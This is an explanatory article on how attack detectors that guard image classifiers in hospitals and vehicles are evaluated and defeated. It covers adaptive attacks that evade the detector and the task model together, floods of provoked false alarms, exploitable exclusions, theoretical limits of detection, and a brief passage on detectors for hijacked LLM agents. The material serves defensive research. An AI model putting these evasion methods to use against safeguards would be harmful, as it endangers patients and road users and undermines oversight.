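# Adversarial Attacks on Attack Detectors in Healthcare and Transport

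## What an attack detector does and how it can be attacked

Hospitals use AI systems to find abnormalities on scans, and vehicles use them to recognise signs, lanes and pedestrians. Someone who can reach the input may be able to alter it so that the system gets it wrong, while a person looking at the same picture notices little or nothing. One proposed safeguard is an attack detector, a second component that checks each input for signs of manipulation and leaves the AI system unchanged. The AI system it protects, which diagnoses the scan or recognises the sign, is called the task model.

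The word "detector" has another meaning in the same literature. An object detector locates things in an image, such as pedestrians or stop signs. It is a task model and often the target of an attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to terms from the US standards agency NIST, uses the word both ways within a few pages. So a report that researchers "evaded a detector" may mean only that they made a camera system miss a stop sign, in a vehicle with no attack detector.

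### One X-ray through the pipeline

Suppose a hospital runs a task model that checks chest X-rays for a collapsed lung. The hospital's safeguard follows a design that Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) built and tested in *Learning to Verify*, using small photographs of everyday objects and house numbers.

A scan arrives and the task model returns "no collapsed lung". A second network, the verifier, receives the same scan and computes its own probability for each possible answer. The pipeline looks up the verifier's probability for the answer that the task model gave, and subtracts it from one:

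A(x) = 1 − p(ŷ | x)

Here x is the scan, ŷ is the task model's answer, p is the verifier's probability and A is the suspicion score. If the verifier gives "no collapsed lung" a probability of 0.9, the score is 0.1, and if it gives 0.2, the score is 0.8.

An attack detector raises an alarm when an image's score exceeds a threshold. Vashagh and Razavi-Far set their thresholds using only clean images. They scored a held-out set, grouped the images by the task model's answer, and set each group's threshold at the value that 95% of its scores fell below. By design, about 5% of clean images then trigger a false alarm, and the measured share on fresh test images was between 5.1% and 5.6%. This procedure controls the false alarm rate but not the share of attacks caught.

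If the threshold for "no collapsed lung" is 0.7 and a scan scores 0.8, the detector flags the scan, and the hospital chooses what the pipeline does next. The pipeline can reject the scan, so that the task model's answer never reaches the patient's record. It can alert the security staff and let the answer through. Or it can refer the scan to a radiologist, who interprets it without the AI's help. Rejection removes a possibly wrong answer, but the patient still needs a diagnosis. Referral provides one but takes a radiologist's time. With 100,000 scans a year and a threshold that flags 5% of them, radiologists would have 5,000 extra scans to read.

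Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, suggested that an alarm could switch off autonomous operation in partly autonomous machines and call for a human, with a warning that someone might be manipulating the system. That helps only if a person is present and has time to react. The detection pipeline consists of the detector with its score, its threshold and the response to an alarm, so a bad response makes the pipeline bad even if the detector is good.

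### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, often slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) formally defines it as an altered input x′ that is close to a natural input x but that the model labels differently. In a targeted attack, the model must also give x′ a label that the attacker chose in advance. This requirement adds nothing for a yes-or-no diagnosis, where only one wrong label is possible, but it matters a good deal for road signs, since mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit sign is more dangerous than mistaking it for a no-parking sign.

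"Close" needs a measure, and the perturbation budget is the largest change that an attack may make under that measure. Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, describe the three in common use:

- L0 counts how many pixels differ, however large the change to each.
- L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Many tiny changes keep it small.
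- L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel, however many pixels change.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far mostly used an L∞ budget of 8/255. On a 256-level brightness scale, this means the attack can change each value by at most 8 levels, or about 3% of the range.

A detection result applies to the attack budget used in the test and may not hold when the budget is measured differently. In the same tests on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, 57% of successful attacks got past the verifier under the L∞ budget, and 96% did under an L2 budget of 3.0. The L2 budget was also larger, because changing all 3,072 values in a photograph by the full 8/255 allowed under the L∞ budget produces an L2 distance of only about 1.7.

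Neither number applies well to a sticker on a road sign, which completely changes a small number of pixels. In practice, the attacker is limited by what passers-by would notice and by whether the sticker still works as distance, angle and light change. Serban and colleagues treat the choice of measure as an open question.

### The main families of attack detector

The most direct approach is to train a second classifier. Metzen and colleagues attached a small network to an intermediate layer of the task model. They froze the task model, made an adversarial version of every training image, and trained the small network to tell originals from altered copies. It outputs the probability that an input is adversarial. Such a detector learns from the attacks its makers thought to include. Their detector also worked on attacks that were similar to the training attack or weaker, but this doesn't show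 how it would handle stronger or unfamiliar ones. The verifier in the X-ray example has a similar design, but it is trained to recover the correct answer from altered images rather than to label them as altered.

Other detectors apply a statistical test to the task model's internal features, the numbers it computes on the way from input to answer. An altered scan may look normal to a radiologist and still produce an unusual pattern in these features. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) names two established tests. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features lie from the typical features of a class, allowing for how much those features normally vary. Local intrinsic dimensionality estimates how many directions the data spread out in around an input, based on the data points whose features are closest to its own.

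A consistency check compares data that should agree. If a vehicle's camera reports a pedestrian, its laser scanner should find something solid at the same place, and the pedestrian should not vanish from one frame to the next. A hospital could compare a new X-ray with the patient's earlier ones. To evade such a check, an attacker has to alter several inputs in matching ways or keep an alteration working over time. Researchers have not settled how much harder this is. Vassilev and colleagues cite some papers in which models that combine several types of data resist attacks somewhat better, and others in which an attack on all the types at once succeeds.

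The last family of detectors checks the sequence of inputs. An attacker who cannot look inside a model often has to submit many slightly different versions of one picture and learn from the model's answers. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed detecting such attacks by looking for runs of similar queries. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), this kind of detector typically needs a store of past queries, a way to measure how similar two queries are, and a threshold.

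Harmless queries can also resemble each other, and *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) lists the resulting false alarms as a weakness of the method. Follow-up X-rays of one patient could cause false alarms, and successive frames from a vehicle's camera could cause even more. The method also fails if the attacker prepares the altered image on a private copy of the model and submits it once, since there are no similar queries to detect. The 2019 paper that proposed the method also introduced "query blinding", a general strategy for attacking it.

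### What the attacker knows

How well any of these detectors works depends heavily on whether the attacker knows it is there. Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors and distinguished three levels of attacker knowledge, which later work has largely kept.

An unaware attacker does not know that a detector exists and targets only the task model. An attacker with partial knowledge knows the detector's type and training method, but not its parameters or exact training data. This attacker can train a substitute detector on similar data, build the altered input against it, and hope for transfer, the tendency of an input built against one model to fool another. An attacker with complete knowledge has the parameters of both the task model and the detector.

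These levels describe knowledge of the detector, while the terms white-box and black-box describe access to a model. A white-box attacker can see the model's internal parameters, and a black-box attacker can see only its outputs or nothing at all. If a hospital pairs a publicly available task model with a privately built detector, for example, an attacker may have white-box access to the model and almost no access to the detector. This could be common because, as Metzen and colleagues point out, the task model's answers usually have to reach a user, whereas the detector's output can stay inside the system. If rejections are visible, though, each attempt still gives the attacker one bit of information.

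An aware attacker shapes the input to fool the task model and pass the attack detector together, which the literature calls an adaptive attack. Metzen and colleagues wrote the attacker's aim as one quantity to make as large as possible:

(1 − σ) · J_task(x) + σ · J_det(x)

J_task is the task model's error on the true answer. J_det is the detector's error on the label "adversarial", so it grows as the detector rates the input less likely to be adversarial. The weight σ lies between 0 and 1. At σ = 0 the attacker ignores the detector, and higher values put more emphasis on evading it. An attacker with complete knowledge can compute which small change to each pixel increases the sum, apply it, and repeat until both models are wrong or the perturbation budget runs out.

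Evaluators often assume that the attacker has complete knowledge, even where no real attacker is likely to have it. They do so because a detector that withstands such an attacker should also withstand one who knows less, provided that the evaluator's attack was competent. A detector that fails against attackers who are unaware of it is also unlikely to stop those who know about it. Serban and colleagues caution that a threat model, which describes an attacker's goals, means and knowledge, defines a hypothetical person who may not exist. Whether an attacker with complete knowledge is worth worrying about varies from one hospital to another.

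### Slipping past, or setting it off

Researchers in spam filtering and network security identified what an attacker might want from a detector well before adversarial images became a research topic. In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) distinguish integrity attacks from availability attacks. An integrity attack gets harmful input through as a false negative. An availability attack usually causes false positives, so that the system rejects legitimate input. One of their examples is a merchant who wants a security system to block a competitor's customers as intruders.

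In the X-ray pipeline, an evasion attack alters a scan so that it gets a wrong diagnosis and a low suspicion score. A false-alarm attack produces high scores on scans that the task model handles correctly, until the staff switch the detector off or the service stops. Lowering the alarm threshold makes evasion harder and false alarms easier to provoke, and raising it does the reverse.

When an attacker deliberately triggers an alarm, the damage depends on how the system responds. An alarm that sends a scan to a radiologist wastes a few minutes of the radiologist's time, but one that takes a vehicle out of autonomous operation may let the attacker stop the vehicle without fooling the task model.

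### Detection rate, false alarm rate and AUC

A detector's detection rate is the share of attacked inputs that it flags at a given threshold, and its false alarm rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags at the same threshold. Together, they describe how well the detector separates attacked inputs from clean ones. A detector can achieve a perfect detection rate by flagging every input, or a perfect false alarm rate by flagging none, so a detection rate means little without the false alarm rate.

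The AUC (area under the curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random attacked input as more suspicious than a random clean one, and 50% is chance. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked four simpler detectors directly, the AUC on CIFAR-10 fell to about 3% or less, so the detectors nearly always scored attacked images as less suspicious than clean ones.

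A detector can have a respectable AUC and still perform poorly in practice, because AUC averages over thresholds that nobody would use. Under an aware L∞ attack on the same photographs, the verifier had an AUC of 79%, but it caught only 39% of the attacks at a 5% false alarm rate and 22% at a 1% rate.

### When attacks are rare

Even a detector with a high detection rate and a low false alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. If the hospital takes 100,000 scans a year, 10 of which are attacked, a detector with a detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 1% would flag 9 or 10 of the attacked scans and about 1,000 of the 99,990 clean ones. If an attacker who knows about the detector cut its detection rate to 10%, it would flag only about 1 of the attacked scans.

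| Per year | Detector works (95%) | Detector defeated (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked scans flagged | 9.5 | 1 |
| Attacked scans missed | 0.5 | 9 |
| False alarms | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| All alarms | 1,009 | 1,001 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 0.9% | 0.1% |

The total changes by eight or nine alarms in a year, but chance alone would change the number of false alarms by about 30 from one year to the next. Nobody could tell from the alarm count that the detector had failed. To find out, the hospital would have to investigate individual alarms well enough to recognise a real attack, or regularly run scans it had altered itself through the pipeline.

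The absence of an alarm is no more informative. Before any check, 1 scan in 10,000 has been attacked. Among the scans that the working detector passes, the figure is about 1 in 200,000. Among those that the defeated detector passes, it is 1 in 11,000, hardly better than with no detector. Yet in both cases well over 99.9% of the passed scans are clean, so everything seems to be in order.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), Axelsson applied the same arithmetic to computer networks, using the example of an installation that logs a million records a day, about 20 of which belong to an intrusion. Even with a perfect detection rate, a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 leaves a third of the alarms false. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are true. The share of true alarms depends mainly on the false alarm rate, and even large differences in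 the detection rate barely change it. The same holds for the hospital, where raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% would add one true alarm every two years. For half of all alarms to be true, the false alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 10,500.

The same effect appears, with less extreme odds, in detectors for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examined detectors meant to catch agents that an attacker has taken over. One detector had an AUC of 88%. When attacks made up 2% of cases and the threshold was set to catch 80% of them, it produced 12.2 false alerts for every true one.

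The false alarm rate also depended on which harmless cases the evaluators used. The detector flagged 12% of ordinary cases and 39% of those chosen to be hard to tell from attacks. In a hospital, scans with implants, unusual anatomy or motion blur would presumably also cause more false alarms, so a rate measured without such scans may be too low.

### How provoked alarms wear a detector down

Axelsson thought that if few alarms were true, a security officer would quickly learn to ignore them all, even with time to check each one. He noted that people who study physical security had long advised defeating electronic alarms in the daytime, when guards are used to false ones. At the hospital, 99 alarms in 100 are false before anyone interferes, so an attacker who wanted staff to ignore alarms would have less to do. *APHRODITE*, a proposal for reducing false alarms in network security, describes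 how an attacker could use a flood of them to overload staff or hide a real attack.

Rusert (2025), in *RedHerring Attack*, tested the idea on detectors that guard text classifiers. The attack added words to a text so that the detector reported an attack while the classifier stayed correct. It required only the labels and confidence scores that both models returned. In one set-up with 1,000 news texts, the detector flagged about 68% of the texts, up from about 18% before the attack, and the classifier was right on 673 of the 685 flagged texts. The alarms were technically correct because the texts had been altered, but a moderator who checked one would find a correct classification and what looked like a false alarm.

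Three people who could see both models' outputs then judged 40 texts of each type. They agreed with the detector on 87% of the unaltered texts, 67% of those altered by an ordinary attack, and 41% of those altered to trigger an alarm. The group was very small and its members agreed only moderately with one another, so the figures suggest little more than a trend.

As a remedy, Rusert also tried disregarding alarms when the classifier is very confident. For one detector, this raised accuracy on the provoked texts from 35% to 83% but lowered it on ordinary attacks from 97% to 89%. The texts predated the remedy, so the test does not cover an attacker who knows about it.

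Staff can weaken a noisy detector without switching it off by adding exclusions, which tell it to ignore whatever keeps triggering it. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, traced nine years of changes to a public collection of rules for spotting attacks in computer logs. The maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 87% of exclusions were still in force three years later. False alarms put staff under considerable pressure to make such edits. The paper cites a security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% were true attacks.

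Each exclusion may be sensible when someone writes it, but 64% of those that named a file or folder could be exploited by any ordinary program that used the right filename. The equivalent in a hospital would be to stop flagging scans from one ageing machine that sets off the detector every morning. An altered scan that appeared to come from that machine would then pass unchecked.

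## What has been proved about the limits of detection

It is unclear how good a detector can be when the attacker knows everything about it. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) proved that detection is only slightly easier than robust classification. Researchers had long thought detection was the easier problem because a detector only has to notice that something is wrong with a scan, whereas a robust classifier has to give the right diagnosis despite the alteration.

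### From a detector to a classifier

Tramèr treats the task model and its attack detector as a single guarded model, which either labels an input or rejects it. The guarded model is robust on an image if it labels the unaltered image correctly and either rejects or correctly labels each altered version within distance ε, the perturbation budget. Its robust accuracy with detection is the share of images on which it is robust. Rejecting an unaltered image counts as an error, so a guarded model that rejects everything scores zero.

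An ordinary classifier cannot reject, so it is robust on an image only if it labels every version within the budget correctly. The theorem states that any guarded model with a given robust accuracy at budget ε yields a classifier with at least the same robust accuracy at budget ε/2. The classifier's accuracy on clean images is also at least as high as the guarded model's. It handles a possibly altered image x̂ as follows:

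1. Run the guarded model on x̂. If it returns a label, output that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and output the label of that image. If there is none, guess.

To see why this works, take an original image x on which the guarded model is robust at budget ε, and let an attacker move it by at most ε/2 to x̂. If the guarded model accepts x̂, its label is correct, because x̂ lies within ε of x. If it rejects x̂, the search must find something, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the guarded model accepts x. The search may find some other image x′ first, but the triangle inequality limits how far away that image can be:

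d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

So x′ also lies within ε of x. Within that distance, the guarded model accepts only images that it labels correctly, and it accepted x′, so the classifier's answer is always right.

Error-correcting codes work the same way. Suppose a sender transmits each bit three times, as 000 or 111. A receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because turning one valid message into the other takes three flips. The receiver can correct only one flipped bit, by choosing the nearer valid message. In Tramèr's construction, clean images correspond to valid messages and the attacker's changes correspond to transmission errors.

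The classifier is far too slow to use. With an L∞ budget of 4/255, each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 photograph can take about nine values, so the number of images to search has more than 2,900 digits. A faster search would have to solve an optimisation problem for which no efficient method is known.

Tramèr argues that the result matters even though the classifier it produces is slow, because robust classification seems to be limited more by data than by computing power, and the construction needs only the data used to build the detector. Adversarial training, which trains a model on altered images, can reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, but the resulting models do much worse on new ones. For one artificial task, other researchers have proved that robustness requires more data however much computing power is available. Tramèr concedes that nobody knows whether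 unlimited computing power when the classifier is used would help with real images.

### From a classifier to a detector

Conversely, a classifier that is robust at budget ε/2 yields a slow guarded model that is robust at ε. The guarded model searches for any image within ε/2 of the input that the classifier labels differently from the input. If it finds one, it rejects the input, and otherwise it returns the classifier's label. To fool it, an attacker would need an altered image x̂ within ε of the original such that the classifier gives x̂ and every image within ε/2 of it the same wrong label. But some image halfway between x̂ and the original lies within ε/2 of both. The classifier would mislabel that image too, which contradicts its robustness at ε/2 on the original.

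This direction lowers accuracy on clean images to the classifier's robust accuracy, because the guarded model rejects every clean image that lies too close to a change of label. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, labels 93.6% of images correctly when they are clean and 75.28% under attack at an L∞ budget of 8/255. If the second figure is exact, the converse gives a detector for budgets up to 16/255 that rejects at least 18% of clean images. At that rate, a hospital with 100,000 scans a year would send 18,000 clean scans to a radiologist.

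Certified results, which count only images with a mathematical guarantee of robustness, suggest that the factor of two is realistic. Tramèr compared a classifier that had a certified robust accuracy of 39% at 4/255 with a separately developed certified detector that reached 37% at 8/255 and was fast enough to run.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, consider Tramèr's construction too computationally demanding to deploy and use a test that needs less computation. They measure an image's margin, the gap between the task model's scores for its top two answers. If a change within the attack budget can shift the scores only by a limited amount, an attack that produces a wrong answer must leave the image with a small margin. Rejecting every image whose margin is below a suitable threshold then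 catches every successful attack within the budget, even if the attacker knows the rule.

It is hard to know how fast the scores can change. No useful limit is known for ordinary networks, so Zhang and colleagues estimate one for each image. On one standard CIFAR-10 network, their detectors caught every attack they tried within the budget, but the mathematical guarantee covered only 62% to 82% of them. One version also rejected 93.6% of clean images at an L2 budget of 0.5. Adversarial training of the task model cut this to 32.2%, with a detection rate of at least 99%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a vehicle could stop safely after a rejection, but this would be useless if the detector rejected a third of ordinary camera frames. False alarms were much rarer at a smaller L2 budget of 0.1, falling to 3.6% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

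### Checking published claims

The theorem lets readers check a detection result without attacking the detector, by asking whether anyone has built a classifier with the same accuracy at half the budget. Tramèr did this for 14 published detectors. Where a paper gave only separate error rates, he subtracted the false alarm rate, the share of missed attacks and the task model's ordinary error from 100%. This can count one image twice, so it may understate the claimed accuracy.

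The claimed results for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier more robust than the best he could find, most of them by a wide margin. One CIFAR-10 detector had a claimed robust accuracy of 75% at an L2 budget of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a budget of 1.45. The best classifier at 1.45 reached 30%. In a few cases the gap was small, such as 43% against 36%, and a slightly better classifier would have closed it.

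Most of the teams had tested their detectors only on fixed attacks by an attacker unaware of the detector, and Tramèr read the results as claims about all attacks within the budget. The theorem does not contradict a claim to catch only certain known attacks. But testing with an aware attacker did not always help. One team did so and reported at most 19% missed attacks and 20% false alarms on CIFAR-10 at an L2 budget of 4.0. With an ordinary error of 5%, that implies a robust accuracy of at least 56%, while the best classifier at a budget of 2.0 reached 10%. For handwritten digits, the same team's budget was larger than the average distance from one digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker with that budget can often replace a digit with a genuine image of another, which leaves nothing for a detector to find. Other researchers later broke several of the 14 detectors in laboratory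 tests.

Tramèr's comparison figures date from 2021 or earlier, and classifiers have improved since. Bunzel used leaderboard figures for models published up to 2024, but RobustBench tests only a few budgets. Some comparisons are still possible because a classifier's robust accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows.

| Data and measure | Claim for the detector | Implied classifier | Best classifier in Tramèr's comparison | Best on RobustBench |
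|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 90% at 1.7 | 90% at 0.85 | 66% | 87.28% at 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 75% at 2.9 | 75% at 1.45 | 30% | 87.28% at 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 81% at 20/255 | 81% at 10/255 | 59% | 75.28% at 8/255 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 80% at 26/255 | 80% at 13/255 | 44% | 75.28% at 8/255 |
| ImageNet, L∞ | 76% at 10/255 | 76% at 5/255 | 30% | 62.12% at 4/255 |

Four of these five claims still imply a classifier better than any on the leaderboard, even though the leaderboard models were tested against attacks with a smaller budget. The true gap may be wider because, as *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) points out, robust accuracy measured by attacking a model is an upper bound, and a stronger attack could lower it.

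The claim of 75% at 2.9 is harder to judge today. RobustBench has no L2 test near 1.45, and 87.28% at 0.5 sets no useful limit there. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) describes a classifier with a certified accuracy of 46.6% at 1.0, but this is a lower bound, and the classifier may withstand real attacks more often. The old gap between 75% and 30% has probably narrowed by an unknown amount.

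The check will also become less useful as classifiers improve. According to *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rises with model size and training set size but levels off near 90%, partly because some of the altered images fool people too.

Tramèr asked authors to report the robust accuracy of the task model and detector together, which makes this comparison direct. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) does so for an attack aware of the detector. Pairing the classifier with the detector raised robust accuracy from 55.88% to 83.08%. If the two had failed independently, the figure would have been 88.10%, so multiplying their separate error rates would have overstated the protection.

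### What the theorem does not cover

The proof requires a measure of distance that satisfies the triangle inequality. Researchers usually measure a sticker or patch by the number of adjoining pixels it covers, which does not satisfy the inequality. For example, two 50-pixel patches on opposite corners of a road sign do not together form a patch of 100 adjoining pixels. L0 distance, which counts changed pixels wherever they are, does satisfy it, but the theorem then applies only to detectors that withstand scattered changes as well as patches. Patch detectors are not designed to withstand scattered changes.

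The guarded model in the theorem also evaluates each input separately. A vehicle's camera image and laser scan can count as one combined input, so the theorem can cover a consistency check between them. It does not cover a detector that flags runs of similar queries, because that detector's output depends on earlier queries.

A larger gap in the theorem concerns computing time. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, learning a robust classifier is computationally infeasible for some artificial tasks. The theorem does not rule out a fast detector for such a task, because the classifier built from that detector would be slow. Tramèr considers a fast way of building the classifier implausible, at least by this method.

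These theorems treat robustness as a worst-case property, so a single altered input that gets past the detector counts as a failure, even if no real attacker would find it. A detector with poor robust accuracy could still stop most attackers who do not know about it, or who can make only a few attempts. A hospital that buys it for that purpose needs evidence about those attackers, which these theorems do not provide.

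### Detection and mitigation with limited computing power

Later work includes the amount of computation in its definitions. *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) describes a game between a defender and an attacker who both have limited resources. The defender trains a model and publishes it, the attacker studies the model and submits an input, and the defender responds. The attacker may submit any input, with no perturbation budget.

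In defence by detection, the defender can only flag the input. The defence succeeds if, with high probability, either the published model is right or the defender flags the input. In defence by mitigation, the defender can also compute a new answer, which must be right unless the defender flags the input. Both defences require the model to be accurate on natural inputs and the defender to flag few of them.

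For classification, the April 2025 version proved that a task allows detection exactly when it allows mitigation. A defender who can detect attacks can mitigate them by repeating the model's answer and keeping the flag. A defender who can mitigate attacks can detect them by flagging every input on which the mitigated answer differs from the model's. Each input has only one correct label, so if the mitigated answer is right and the model's is different, the model must be wrong. The verifier in the X-ray example uses the same idea. Neither conversion needs the enormous search in Tramèr's construction. The result is weaker than it may sound because a defender who mitigates is also allowed to flag.

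Gluch and Goldwasser revised the paper in October 2026, with Struss as a third author and under a new title. The revision asks when extra computing power lets a single attack fool every defender in a class. It measures each party by its size, the number of gates in its circuit, which is roughly its running time. For single inputs, the definitions are as follows:

- A transferable attack produces inputs that every defender up to a given size answers wrongly at or above a stated rate. Every such defender also flags these inputs at nearly the same rate as natural ones.
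- An adversarial defence publishes an accurate model and a rule for flagging inputs, and keeps some random choices private. Against every attacker up to a given size, either the model's error on the attacker's inputs stays below a stated rate, or the rule flags them at a rate that differs by a stated amount from the rate for natural inputs.
- An active adversarial defence may also compute a new answer after it receives the input. This answer must be accurate on natural inputs, and it replaces the model's answer in the condition on errors.

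The main result on classification is a dichotomy for tasks with two possible labels. Let S be a computing budget and e an error rate below 1/25. Suppose a learner of size √S/(4 log S) can produce, with probability at least 1 − e, a model with an error below e. Suppose also that the inputs and the description of the model are small enough for a learner of that size. Then at least one of the following exists:

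- a transferable attack, of size at most a constant times S, against all defenders of size up to √S/log S. They answer wrongly at an average rate of at least 10e, and their flag rates for attacked and natural inputs differ by less than e.
- an adversarial defence, of size at most a constant times S plus the cost of running the model, against all attackers of size up to 3√S/(4 log S). For each attacker, either the model's error is below 25e or the flag rates differ by at least e²/2.

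Whichever one exists is guaranteed only for about half of all input lengths, in the limit. In both cases the winning side needs roughly the square of the other side's computing power. Ignoring logarithmic factors, if the other side uses a million gates, the winning side needs a trillion.

The proof sets up a game between attackers and defenders, all of them small circuits. A defender scores for correct answers and for telling attacked inputs from natural ones. Each side has a nearly optimal strategy that picks at random from a fairly short list of circuits, and one larger circuit can contain the whole list. If the attackers' strategy keeps the score low against every small defender, it is a transferable attack. Otherwise, the defenders' strategy can be turned into a defence. This defence tosses a private coin to decide whether to flag the inputs that the strategy flags or those on which the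 strategy's answer differs from the published model's.

The dichotomy doesn't promise a detector that could pick out individual attacked scans. With e at 1%, the defence can meet its definition even if its flag rates for clean and attacked scans differ by only 0.005 percentage points. A hospital's rule that flagged 1% of clean scans could qualify by flagging 1.005% of attacked ones, or even 0.995%, since the definition accepts a difference in either direction. Unlike the 2025 definition of detection, it also sets no limit on false alarms.

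Both outcomes occur. For a transferable attack, Gluch and Goldwasser and Struss use a task in which each natural input contains a bit and an encrypted copy of it, and the correct label is the encrypted bit. The model can therefore read the label from the visible bit. The attacker submits a random visible bit next to an encryption of another random bit. Without the key, no efficient defender can spot a mismatch or predict the label noticeably better than by guessing. Adding a similar encrypted field to the inputs of any other two-label task makes that task vulnerable to the same kind of attack. This rules out a detection method that works for every classification task, but it has little bearing on X-rays, which contain no such field.

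One adversarial defence is for a task in which the label is 1 for every number above some unknown cut-off. The defender keeps the training examples and flags any number that could have either label given those examples. The model can be wrong only on flagged numbers, so the defence works against attackers of any size. In this task, a few examples determine the right label for almost every number, which is hardly true of medical images or road scenes.

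The revision restates the main conclusions of the 2025 version. For classification, a defender gains no fundamental advantage by computing a new answer after seeing the input, because such an active defence can be converted into an ordinary one of about the same total size. For generative tasks, which have many valid answers, the advantage can be real. Drafting radiology reports would be an example, since two reports can differ without either being wrong.

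The proof for generative tasks uses an artificial task with levels of difficulty, in which every valid answer is itself a harder question. The attacker feeds the model its own answers until it fails, then submits the question it failed on in encrypted form, which hides the question's difficulty. Any model fixed in advance eventually fails, but a defender who starts from the submitted question only has to go one level higher. In the version of the task based on data, going up that level requires about the square root of the number of examples used in training. The result rests on strong cryptographic assumptions. It remains open whether some classification task allows neither a transferable attack nor an adversarial defence when the stronger side's advantage is less than quadratic.

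## Laboratory tests of attack detectors on image classifiers

Researchers attack a particular detector to find out how well it works, because they can't derive this from the equivalence theorem. Since 2017, several teams have acted as aware attackers against detectors published by others and measured how often their attacks succeeded.

### How to build an aware-attacker test

The evaluator combines the attacker's two goals, fooling the task model and evading the detector, into one quantity called the objective, as Metzen and colleagues did with their sum. The search then follows the objective's gradient, the combination of small pixel changes that improves the objective fastest.

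Carlini and Wagner started from an attack on the task model alone, which makes this sum as small as possible:

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′)

The first term is the squared L2 distance between the altered image x′ and the original x. The term ℓ shrinks as the task model's score for the attacker's chosen label overtakes its scores for the other labels. The constant c balances the two terms. If c is too small, the image hardly changes and keeps its label, but if c is too large, the label changes and the image no longer resembles the original. The attack therefore tries different values of c until it finds one that works.

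To include a detector, they merged it with the task model into a single classifier with an extra label, "adversarial". They set that label's score to be highest exactly when the detector raises an alarm. If the merged classifier gives an image the attacker's label, the image has fooled the task model and passed the detector, so the original attack can run unchanged on the merged classifier.

The result depends on the alarm threshold, so the evaluator has to fix the false alarm rate first. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting at least the detection rate at a false alarm rate of 1%. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) reports the share of attacks that succeed at a false alarm rate of 5%. An attack succeeds only if the task model misclassifies the image and the detector does not flag it. A success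 rate of 94% could therefore mean that the task model misclassified every image and the detector flagged 6% of them, or that the task model misclassified 94% and the detector flagged none.

### Why a bad objective flatters a detector

An attack can fail because the detector is good or because the search went wrong, and the detection rate alone doesn't show which. One of the detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested uses dropout, which switches off random parts of the task model. The detector runs each image through about 30 of these altered versions and raises an alarm if their answers vary too much. When the attacks used the merged classifier as their objective, the detector still caught 60% of them. An evaluator who stopped there would have reported that the detector was fairly strong.

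Carlini and Wagner traced the problem to their own objective. The detector's measure of variation came from probabilities, which can differ by several orders of magnitude from one image to another, so no value of c suited the whole search. They switched to a simpler objective, which was to make every thinned version in a fixed set give the attacker's label. If they all agree, the variation is already low. This attack succeeded 98% of the time against the same detector.

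Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, describe several signs that an attack is faulty. An attack with no limit on distortion must eventually succeed because it can completely obscure the original image, so a success rate below 100% points to a fault in the attack. An attack that takes the defence into account should do clearly better than one that doesn't. More steps or new starting points should barely change the result. One defence they examined, a group of classifiers with no detector, had a published accuracy of 48% under attack. Tripling the step size lowered this to 26%, and running 250 steps lowered it to 10%. Repeated attempts and a different kind of attack reduced it to zero.

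They also found objectives for which a higher value did not mean a better attack, so even a perfect search would not have fixed the attack. This mistake is easy to make with detectors, because the evaluator has to turn a threshold, a random test or a count of steps into something with a usable gradient. Vashagh and Razavi-Far therefore ask evaluators to attack each detector directly, check that the images stay within the budget, and report how often the attack succeeded, so that a detector doesn't seem robust just because the attack was weak.

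### Ten detectors and three levels of knowledge

Carlini and Wagner took their ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose detectors. Seven had no public code, even after Carlini and Wagner wrote to the designers, so they rebuilt those from the descriptions. They used two collections of small images, the 70,000 handwritten digits in MNIST and the photographs in CIFAR-10. Without a detector, their task models classified 99.4% of the digits and 91.5% of the photographs correctly. Every attack had to make the task model output a label chosen in advance.

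One of the detectors retrains the task model with an extra label for adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner trained it on examples from the same attack they used to test it, which favoured the detector. It caught 98.5% of attacks on digits made without knowledge of the detector, and the model still correctly classified about half of the digits the detector missed.

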